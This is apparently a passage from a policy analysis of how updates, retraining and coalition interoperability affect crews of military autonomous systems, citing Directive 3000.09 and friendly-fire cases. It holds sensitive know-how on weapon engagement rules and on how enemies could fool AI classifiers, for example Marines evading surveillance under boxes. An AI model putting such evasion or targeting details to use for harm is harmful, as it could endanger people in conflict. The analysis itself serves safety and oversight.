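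| Retraining between missions | Hours, or a day or two | Only if both receive the same new version |
| Learning during a mission | None, unless the machine reports the change | No, because each machine learns from different events |

Retraining between missions can produce many versions of a system. If five units each retrain their own systems every two days, they will create 75 versions in a month. A central team sending the same update to all five on the same schedule would create 15. An operator who moved between the units would then already have experience with the version in use, which would not be the case if each unit retrained its own.

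A system that learns during a mission, called a self-adapting system, is even harder to test and train for, because neither testers nor crews can work in advance with the version that will be running an hour later. DARPA's LINC programme requires the machine to notify its operator when its controls have changed, but a slight shift in how a classifier identifies hostile aircraft is not as simple to report.

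Commanders can also change how a machine behaves without changing its software. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to decide whether to attack once a drone had identified a possible target. If commanders removed that requirement, the drone would act differently with the same software, and the crew would need the same notice and training as for an update.

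### The case for adapting anyway

Even if a force stops updating the software, the situations in which it fails can change, because the enemy changes too. If the enemy introduces a decoy that fools the machine in four situations it used to handle, the crew faces the same four uncorrected errors as after an incompatible update, but receives no change note. Jules Hurst, in a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute (2025), writes that algorithms always need retraining when their environment changes, and that people who work with one must know roughly how accurate it is in different scenarios. A force therefore has to retrain the machine while keeping the crew's knowledge of its accuracy up to date.

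The strongest argument for changing machines quickly comes from West, Keene and two colleagues, a group that includes two Australian Army officers. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, they argue that the side that adapts more quickly gains the advantage in war. They want units to be able to update software within 24 to 48 hours of noticing something new. They call adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology, and propose changing machines between engagements.

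They support this with three cases. In mid-2022, Russian forces used new camouflage and decoys that confused the software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer technicians retrained it on fresh images, and within days a patch let drones in the field find Russian positions again. In an American exercise, Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. In a NATO exercise, jamming cut the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted different radios and an optical link overnight.

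These cases show that fast changes can restore a lost ability. They don't show how the changes affected people's ability to predict the machines, and West and colleagues give no error rates before or after the Ukrainian patch. Their claim that the Marines would have failed on later days against a retrained system is plausible but untested. A system trained to detect people under cardboard boxes might also start reporting every box as a person.

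Suppose, to use invented figures, the enemy changes tactics every 14 days, and each change degrades a classifier until someone retrains it. If engineers send out a fix in two days, the classifier is degraded 14 percent of the time. If testing and crew training add three days, this rises to 36 percent. A force that allows two months for each release will usually fight with a degraded machine. A commander might therefore accept a hurried update even after reading about Bansal's experiments.

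West and colleagues also see a danger in letting every unit make its own changes. The Ukrainian patch had no formal quality control, and when soldiers work separately with local technicians, their systems can end up configured differently, which makes it harder for units to operate together. Australian mission command lets soldiers decide how to carry out an order but doesn't authorise them to modify their equipment. West and colleagues propose a specialist support element to adapt systems for the whole force, and rules that would let authorised units make limited software changes. This would keep much of the speed and avoid the 75 versions.

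### Ways to limit the damage

| Remedy | What the crew has to relearn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version for a deployment | Nothing about the software | The enemy has longer to find and use its faults |
| Scheduled releases with change notes and drills | The listed changes | Urgent fixes wait for the schedule |
| Adaptation within tested bounds | The bounds, once | The right response may lie outside them |
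| Automatic return to the old version | Both versions, and when the system switches | The switch may itself surprise the crew |
| Joint learning by person and machine | The machine's latest habits, continuously | A replacement doesn't know them |

A scheduled release is the easiest remedy to fit into an SOP. Its change note should begin with what has become worse, because developers will naturally announce the improvements first. An invented example might read: "Version 8 may label a hovering helicopter as a drone, which Version 7 did not do. Version 8 is better at finding small drones over water. Modes, orders and limits are unchanged." An operator can act on these details, but not on a statement such as "accuracy improved from 90 to 94 percent."

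The refresher drill should then use those differences. An instructor could play 20 recorded tracks, pause before the machine labels each one, and ask the crew to predict the label. The set should include new failures, old failures that the update has fixed, and tracks that the update doesn't affect. Without the unaffected tracks, the crew may leave the drill distrusting every label. At three minutes a track, the drill takes each crew an hour, which is a heavy but possible burden if releases come every two days and a trivial one if they come every three months.

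Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two briefs the Army uses to check that people have understood a new plan. In the confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In the back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. After an update, a crew could give a back brief by telling an instructor which tracks it will now check and which it will stop checking. Crews should also state the system's version number at every change of watch, since the incoming crew may have trained on a different one.

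Bounded adaptation allows changes only within limits that testers have already examined. West and colleagues give the example of a counter-drone jammer, which becomes useless if its settings are fixed and the enemy moves to another frequency. They want operators to be able to change its band and power. If the jammer has ten bands and five power levels, testers can try all 50 combinations. Testers can't check every version of a neural network that retraining might produce, because it has millions of adjustable values, but they can still set bounds on what it is allowed to do, such as the area in which it may fire.

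Automatic reversion returns the system to its previous version when performance falls below a set level. This suits functions whose errors the machine can measure, such as holding a course. It works less well for identification, because crews may need hours to find out what a track really was, and some never do. The enemy may also have learned to fool the old version. Reverting in the middle of a raid gives the crew an unannounced change when they are least able to adjust to it, so the system should normally wait until the engagement is over before reverting, then report which version it has returned to.

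### Learning together

Some researchers hope to avoid these interruptions by having the person and the machine learn from each other continuously. Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment on swapping roles with a robot was a small, safe version of the idea. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model for military staffs. It tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the machine's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the machine's authority and the person's workload. Explanations from the machine build the person's expertise, and feedback from the person builds the machine's competence, which otherwise declines as conditions change. The machine's authority should fall when uncertainty rises:

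rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The weights come from a simulated case in which a planner and an AI system spent an hour assessing whether a cyber attack on a city's air defences would cause disproportionate harm to civilians. Expertise, competence and trust rose together for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed too quickly for the oversight process to reduce the machine's authority gradually, so its authority dropped abruptly. The attack met the model's test of proportionality for only 44 percent of the hour, so the planners would have had to delay it.

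The abrupt drop is a useful warning for designers of automatic reversion, because a machine that suddenly loses authority also returns its work to the crew. The rest of the simulation is weak evidence. It contained no human operators, and the formulas don't always do what Maathuis and Cools intend. The starting values for trust (0.40) and shared awareness (0.25) together add 0.27 to the rate at which the machine's authority changes. Uncertainty, measured from 0 to 1, can subtract at most 0.25, so the machine would still gain authority when uncertainty was at its maximum. The published workload formula also lowers the load when the person does more of the work by hand.

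Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with people and a robot in a simulated search and rescue, in which structured joint learning helped people understand their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Even a successful pair can develop habits that no one else knows, the problem described earlier for separately trained partners. Joint learning may suit a planner who keeps the same assistant for months. But a crew's members can change overnight, so they need a machine whose behaviour in decisions about permission to fire doesn't depend on who used it last.

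### Retesting after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires tests after changes to a weapon system that has passed its initial operational testing. The amount of testing depends on what changed.

| Change | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Any further change | Tests that critical safety features have not degraded, with a search for new operating states |
| A new or revised operating state | Additional tests to describe how the system behaves in it |
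| A change in how the system moves between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| Substantially different algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures | A new senior review before development and again before fielding, if the system is of a kind that needs one and the change goes beyond what officials approved |

The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how the additional tests apply. The directive is compatible with fast updates. The Department of Defense requires automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and before fielding a system it wants evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

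The directive leaves a gap for crews, though. A retrained classifier may have the same operating states and transitions as before. Testing would then reveal its four new failures only if testers counted them as damage to a critical safety feature. The services must periodically review training and TTPs, but the directive doesn't tie that review to each release. A programme could therefore meet the retesting rules and still send a crew a machine that fails where they don't expect it to. Adding the compatibility score and a list of new failures to the test report would help close the gap with little extra work, since engineers can run both versions on the same recorded tracks overnight.

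The directive has no separate rule for systems that learn in service. Read literally, it would require testing after every change the system learned, which is impossible during a mission. Bounded adaptation could avoid this problem if testers examine the whole permitted range beforehand. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI specifically calls for regular reviews of reliability as systems learn and evolve. Both are statements of principle and don't specify how often to retest or what result is good enough.

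The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how the American rules work in practice. The rules would also cover more changes if the Pentagon accepted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system. Retraining a targeting model would then count as modifying a weapon, even if no launcher or drone changed.

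### How long approval takes

Testing a new version with crews takes far longer than testing the software alone. Supporting a failure rate under 1 percent requires 300 failure-free exercises, which would take 75 days at four a day. A force that releases a new version every two days would have replaced the tested one 37 times by then. Crewed tests of a minor release therefore have to concentrate on situations where the new version behaves differently from the old one, and full tests have to wait for major releases.

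Recent American policy pushes for faster approvals. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it tells approvers to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and to give interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The memorandum also says that buying or delivering a system is a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it.

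The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance, so some details may have changed (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

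The rule makes sense for a jammer that one service has already tested and another wants to buy. It is harder to apply to a retrained classifier, because the hardware and intended use are the same and the average accuracy has probably gone up. A reviewer who looked only at those facts could easily decide that nothing material had changed, even if the new version had begun to mistake friendly helicopters for drones.

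That reviewer needs to know which version a unit has and what it was trained on. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use when AI helps to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule covers programmers' tools, but the same record for the model in a fielded weapon would let a unit trace a new fault to the release that introduced it. It would also show which other units had the same fault and needed a warning before their next watch.

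## Connecting crews and machines from different services and countries

A warning about a faulty software release normally goes to the units that use the system. Nearby pilots, ships and foreign batteries also have to operate around the system, although they have never trained on it and may not know which mode it is in. Over months of practice, its own crew can learn how it behaves, but the others see only what it does, perhaps for a few seconds, and have to guess the rest.

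Machines can also act in ways that other machines aren't prepared for, as happened when researchers paired separately trained agents in the card game Hanabi. A developer who tests a drone only with its own operators and identical drones learns little about how it will behave beside another company's drone.

### Why exchanging data isn't enough

Suppose that two batteries from different countries are defending a port against six missiles. Their radars share every track, so both crews see all six. Each battery has three interceptors ready and picks three missiles by its own logic. If their choices are unrelated, there is a one in four chance that neither battery picks a given missile. On average, 1.5 missiles would go unengaged and both batteries would fire at another 1.5. Better data wouldn't help, but a simple shared rule would, such as assigning the three northern missiles to the northern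 battery and the rest to the southern one.

Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff make a similar distinction in their work on teams of autonomous ground and air vehicles. A vehicle acting alone needs information about its surroundings, its own condition, the enemy, the rules of engagement and the right tactics. To act with others, it also needs information about the state, capabilities and intent of its commanders, peers and subordinates. A message giving a drone's position and speed covers part of its state but not what it will do next.

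### The *Vincennes* and a reused track number

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was exchanging tracks with other American ships, and this exchange may have added to the crew's confusion. Later reconstructions give the following sequence:

1. The *Vincennes* labelled the airliner track 4474.
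2. The frigate *Sides* labelled the same aircraft 4131.
3. The ships' linked systems matched the two tracks and kept the number 4131.
4. The number 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft far away, which was descending.
5. The cruiser's captain asked what 4474 was doing, and someone told him that it was descending.

If this is right, the captain received correct information about the wrong aircraft, one that was descending and so looked like an attacker. The cruiser's recordings later showed that the airliner was climbing.

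The last two steps are the least certain. The Navy's investigation attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The cruiser was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, an operator had wrongly linked the airliner to a military identification code, and the airliner's pilots did not answer radio warnings. The reused number was therefore at most one of several causes.

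The remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. An SOP can require operators to give a rough position with every track number. An operator who heard "4474, north of us, 15 miles" would have found a different aircraft under that number and had a reason to query it. The system could also alert everyone who had recently used a track's old number when that number changed.

### The *Hessen* and an unclaimed drone

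In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen*, on a European Union mission to protect shipping in the Red Sea, detected a drone that did not identify itself as friendly. The crew asked partners in the area whether the drone was theirs. Nobody claimed it, and the frigate fired two missiles, which both failed and fell into the sea. According to German press reports, the drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, apparently on a mission outside the naval operations the crew had consulted.

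When no ally claims an unidentified aircraft, that is useful evidence only if the crew's question reached everyone who might own it. Several forces were using the same airspace under different commands, so a crew could follow a sensible procedure and still not reach the drone's owner. A shared list of drone flights would have helped if it had included the separate American mission, although secrecy may be why such missions stay off these lists.

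The case has little to do with autonomy, because people flew the drone by remote control and the frigate's crew decided to fire. Much of the public detail also comes from news reports rather than a published inquiry.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

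That wording suggested missiles fired from the ground, but later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that quoted three people familiar with initial accounts. A single pilot fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, which also relies on the Journal. Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had recently killed six American troops at a port.

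An online video seems to show the F/A-18 attacking from close enough for its pilot to see what he was shooting at, but The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger by the Day* raises the possibility that the pilot attacked an ally deliberately, but describes this as hard to believe. If the attack was deliberate, there is very little to learn from the case about procedures.

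Seven months later, the cause was still not public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses but gives no explanation. Valduga (2026) also reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information has not fully explained the misidentification.

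The public evidence so far suggests that in the Kuwait friendly fire incident a person in a crewed fighter shot at other crewed fighters, which would make it a failure between allies. New Lines' early commentary, *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, treats the incident as a warning about AI, but the evidence doesn't yet support that reading. Kuwait had bought its fighters from the United States and the two forces had been partners for decades, which makes the case more worrying for anyone hoping that shared equipment will produce shared behaviour.

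MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, judged that American forces in many theatres were not ready to run air and missile defence effectively with their allies. It considered Central Command's area better prepared, with networks, data-sharing agreements and trust built over decades of coalition operations. Even there, an American general described much deeper integration as a goal still to be reached.

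### Standards for behaviour

Each of these cases depended on human decisions. In *Lessons in Learning* (2025), Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what happens when autonomous systems have to make such decisions near one another. He observes that existing technical standards mostly cover interfaces, or how machines communicate. He wants the Pentagon to explore behavioural standards, which are rules on how a machine must act towards others in a shared space. These would standardise machine behaviour to the same degree that armed forces already standardise operator training and tactics, techniques and procedures.

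People can often coordinate without a rule. Two pilots who meet unexpectedly, for example, can talk or guess from experience which way the other will turn. Autonomous systems can't rely on such informal coordination, as CNAS (2025) notes in its summary of Wallin's argument, so developers have to program it in advance, even for systems from different companies. An invented example of a behavioural standard is "A drone that loses its link climbs to its assigned return height, waits 30 seconds, then flies home by the published route." A pilot who knew this rule could keep clear of any manufacturer's drone that followed it.

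Wallin would have each military service assign leaders to keep its systems interoperable. Testing authorities would certify that systems expected to encounter each other in combat are compatible. Developers would share simulation tools so that one company could test how its drone behaves around another company's before either drone flies.

Wallin's report also divides conflicts between autonomous systems into two classes, both with features that crewed platforms lack, and places systems on an interoperability continuum by how well they can work together. Its case studies come from the US military's successes and failures. The scale below, which is separate from Wallin's, illustrates how a continuum could help a buyer decide what to require of two drones and how to test it.

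| Level | What the two drones can do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Work in different areas or at different times | Check that each stays inside its boundary |
| Aware | Share positions and avoid each other | Send them along crossing routes |
| Coordinated | Follow the same rule on who gives way and who fires | Give both the same target |
| Joint | Divide a task, and divide it again if one drops out | Remove one drone halfway through |

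A drone's place on such a scale depends on which drone it is paired with. It might work jointly with others of its own model but have to stay separate from an ally's. Two drones that will never share airspace can stay at the first level, and the money is better spent on pairs that will. A drone that learns or receives frequent updates might move down the scale without anyone noticing, so testers would have to repeat the trials after a major update.

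### Two munitions and one vehicle

Wallin opens with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what appears to be an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that circle near a target and then dive into it, from two different manufacturers. The commander needs both to hit the tank to be sure of disabling it. On the way, one munition classifies the vehicle as a tank, but the other classifies it, with high confidence, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from referring the disagreement to a person, and their batteries are running low.

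He suggests that the original sighting might take priority, that any doubt might call off the strike, or that each munition might act on its own logic. An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose nine in ten vehicles reported by the surveillance drone are enemy tanks and the rest are friendly carriers. Each of the two munitions identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Under every rule, both munitions attack if they both identify a tank and hold off if they both identify a friendly vehicle. The table gives the results for 1,000 reports.

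| Rule when the munitions disagree | Tanks both attack | Tanks only one attacks | Tanks neither attacks | Friendly carriers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surveillance drone's label decides | 898 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Any doubt stops the attack | 812 | 0 | 88 | Fewer than 1 |
| Each acts on its own label | 812 | 86 | 2 | 10 |

The munitions label the target differently in 95 of the 1,000 cases. Because they are equally accurate, their opposite labels cancel out, and the surveillance drone's estimate of nine in ten still stands. Attacking in these cases therefore gains about nine tanks for every friendly carrier attacked. A commander with no friendly troops in the area might use the first rule, but one whose own column is passing through should certainly use the second. The third rule does badly on both counts because it attacks as many friendly carriers as the first and reliably disables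 no more tanks than the second.

Suppose the manufacturers each choose a sensible rule, but different ones. One munition defers to the surveillance drone and the other stops at any doubt. When they disagree, the first attacks and the second holds off, which gives the same results as the bottom row. Neither company could find a mistake by testing its own product, and the munitions exchanged their labels correctly. A behavioural standard would require both munitions to accept the same rule, which the commander could set before launch and hear in the read-back.

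The standard would also need a default for when jamming cuts the link between the munitions, because the first two rules depend on each munition having the other's label. Holding off is the safer default near friendly forces, but it would let an enemy with a good jammer protect its tanks.

### What interface standards fix

Standards bodies and armed forces have put most of their effort into interfaces. Three well-known examples work at different points between the commander and the machine.

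| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586, NATO's interface for drone control | How control stations and drones from different makers exchange commands and data | How a drone behaves when a command is unclear or the link fails |
| C2SIM, a format for machine-readable orders | How an order states who does what, where and when | How the machine carries the order out |
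| A-GRA, the US Air Force's reference architecture for autonomy | How mission software connects to an aircraft, so that either can be replaced | Whether two companies' software makes the same choices |

STANAG 4586 defines levels of control over a drone, from receiving its data second-hand to launching and landing it. A Dutch operator could therefore take over an Italian drone's camera without taking over its flight. The operator would still need to know the drone's default behaviour, such as where it goes when it runs low on fuel.

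Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that people use it. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes a drone control system that had influenced the development of STANAG 4586. The US Navy had adopted the system as its standard product, but it had not come into wide use.

With machine-readable orders, a headquarters can send one order to command systems, simulators and robots from several countries without anyone retyping it. This removes copying mistakes and some translation problems. But two robots could correctly read every field of the order "Vehicle 7, occupy Hill 210 by 0600" and still take different routes, one following the road and the other cutting through an allied position. Miller's plays are more specific because each play's name also limits how the machine may reach the goal. A coalition could combine the two by adding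 a field for the play to each order, provided every member had agreed on what the play allowed.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) lets the Air Force change the software on an uncrewed wingman without buying a new aircraft, so companies such as Collins Aerospace and Shield AI can compete to supply that software. As a result, two drones that look identical to a pilot flying alongside them may turn, wait or attack differently. A squadron's procedures would have to name the software and its version as well as the aircraft.

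European researchers have paid a little more attention to the crew. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* describes INTERACT, a project involving organisations from 11 countries. It proposes standard interfaces between uncrewed systems and a common design for the screens and controls people use. A shared screen design would help an operator posted to an ally's unit, though the operator could make a mistake if a familiar button does something different on the ally's machine.

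A company gains if a standard resembles what it already makes, so it matters who recommends one. The industry leaders who called for shared definitions and technical layers in War on the Rocks declare a commercial interest in selling autonomy to the Pentagon. Their argument may still be right, but a company can meet a requirement for interfaces much more easily than one for predictable behaviour.

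### What allies have to agree

Engineers can't decide who may authorise a machine to fire. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, compares the wording several allies use.

| Authority | Standard for people's role |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |

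The same laws of war apply to all of them. The Cove's article describes the three versions as closely related, but they imply different procedures, training and records for the person making the decision. Australia issued a policy on military AI in March 2026, but according to the article, the country's published doctrine hasn't yet turned the principles into a standard for commanders. In practice, an Australian working with allies follows whatever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool.

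The article illustrates this with a scenario in which an ally's AI model recommends a strike at 02:47, with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise it, of which the legal officer can use 30, and has never met the people who built the picture of the target. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The two forces should settle this question at the planning conference, because asking it during those 90 seconds leaves less time to check the target.

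The article offers several draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identity and a flag for the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item. In another, staff flag a recommendation if the model came from a partner or has changed recently. The flag triggers a later review but doesn't stop the strike. A third gives the legal officer five questions, including whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the ally's standard. Asking and answering all five in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, so most answers would have to be ready beforehand. The article reports no trials of these procedures.

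National restrictions create a similar problem for air defence. Suppose Country A lets its battery fire automatically at missiles, while Country B requires one of its own officers to approve every shot, which takes 20 seconds. A coalition commander who orders "all batteries to automatic" will get automatic fire only from A. An SOP could record these differences and assign targets accordingly, for example by giving A every missile that the radars detect less than 30 seconds before the last useful moment to launch an interceptor. It should also state whether B's crew will obey a cease-fire order directly from the coalition commander, or only after its national officer repeats it.

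Governments don't always want to publish such restrictions, because an enemy could send its missiles towards the slower battery. But crews who depend on that battery still need to know which targets it will engage and how quickly. A planner could tell them this without explaining the national law or policy behind the limits.

#### Sharing test results

An ally also needs to know how often a machine is wrong. The owner may refuse to say, since an enemy who learned the error rates could exploit them, and the manufacturer may want to protect its model. As a partial solution, the ally could send recorded tracks of its own aircraft, and the owner could run them through the system and return the labels. The ally would then learn how often the system mistakes its aircraft for hostile ones without seeing the software. If 300 independent tracks produced no mistakes, the 3/n rule would support a claim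 that the error rate is under 1 percent in similar conditions. The owner would have to repeat the run after each update, and the ally would have to trust the owner with the recordings.

Mistrust can affect whether allies fight together at all. CNA, a research organisation that studies American military operations, reported that allies were concerned about the use of autonomous systems in war and warned that these concerns could strongly affect coalition operations. *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (Wasser and Wallin, 2025) argues that coalitions should lay the foundations of interoperable AI now, while each country is still building its own systems.

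#### Exercising together

Crews need to practise a written agreement just as they would any other procedure. DefenseScoop's *Achieving digital integration across allies* describes Project Convergence, an exercise in connecting allied forces where American and British soldiers worked together in early 2024. Exercises like this usually show whether the networks connect. They could also include the prediction test, but put the questions to people outside the machine's own crew. An evaluator might pause the exercise and ask a British pilot how an American battery will respond to his aircraft if he keeps flying. A wrong answer would reveal a gap even if the battery's own crew had answered every question correctly.

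Exercises should include a unit that joins late with only the written procedures to work from, because real coalitions gain members at short notice. The cruiser *Gettysburg*'s strike group had too little practice together even though its members all belonged to one navy, so allies who meet once a year should expect more problems.

### Whether common standards slow everyone down

The main objection to common standards is that they take too long. Ukrainian soldiers and technicians patch their drones within days, whereas allies can spend years agreeing on a standard. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, criticises the Pentagon's top-down pursuit of a network that connects everything. It proposes instead that commanders start with their most important missions and integrate the systems each mission needs.

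This approach reduces the number of pairs of systems engineers would have to check. If 30 kinds of system all had to work with each other, there would be 435 pairs. If they were divided into six missions of five systems each, and each system only had to work with others in its mission, there would be 60. *Technology and Trust*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, finds that networking existing command systems is feasible, though progress is piecemeal.

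But the bottom-up approach works only for partners who expect to meet. The *Hessen* and the Reaper apparently belonged to different missions, so neither mission's planners would have listed that pair. A few common rules would cover such encounters by setting out how to identify yourself, who gives way, and what a machine does when it loses its link. These rules can stay the same while developers change everything else. The Hudson Institute itself says that joint operations now need doctrinal as well as technical integration.

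A common standard could also spread a common fault. In the example of the two munitions, under the rule that any doubt stops the attack, they attacked a friendly carrier only once in 4,000 reports, because both had to make the same mistake independently. If they shared a classifier and always made the same mistakes, this would happen once in 200 reports, 20 times as often. Allies should therefore standardise the rule for settling disagreements but keep their classifiers different. Shared simulators carry a milder version of this risk, because every developer would miss whatever the simulator left out. Wallin recommends pairing them with live tests, which could catch some of these omissions.

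A fault in the rule itself would still affect every ally that adopted it. An enemy who knew that an attack stops when one munition's classification is uncertain could stop attacks by painting tanks with markings that confuse only one of the two classifiers. Keeping the rule secret would help for a while, but dozens of companies and several governments would have to know it. A more practical approach would be to let commanders switch between a few tested rules, and to have an opposing team try to exploit each one before any ally adopts it.
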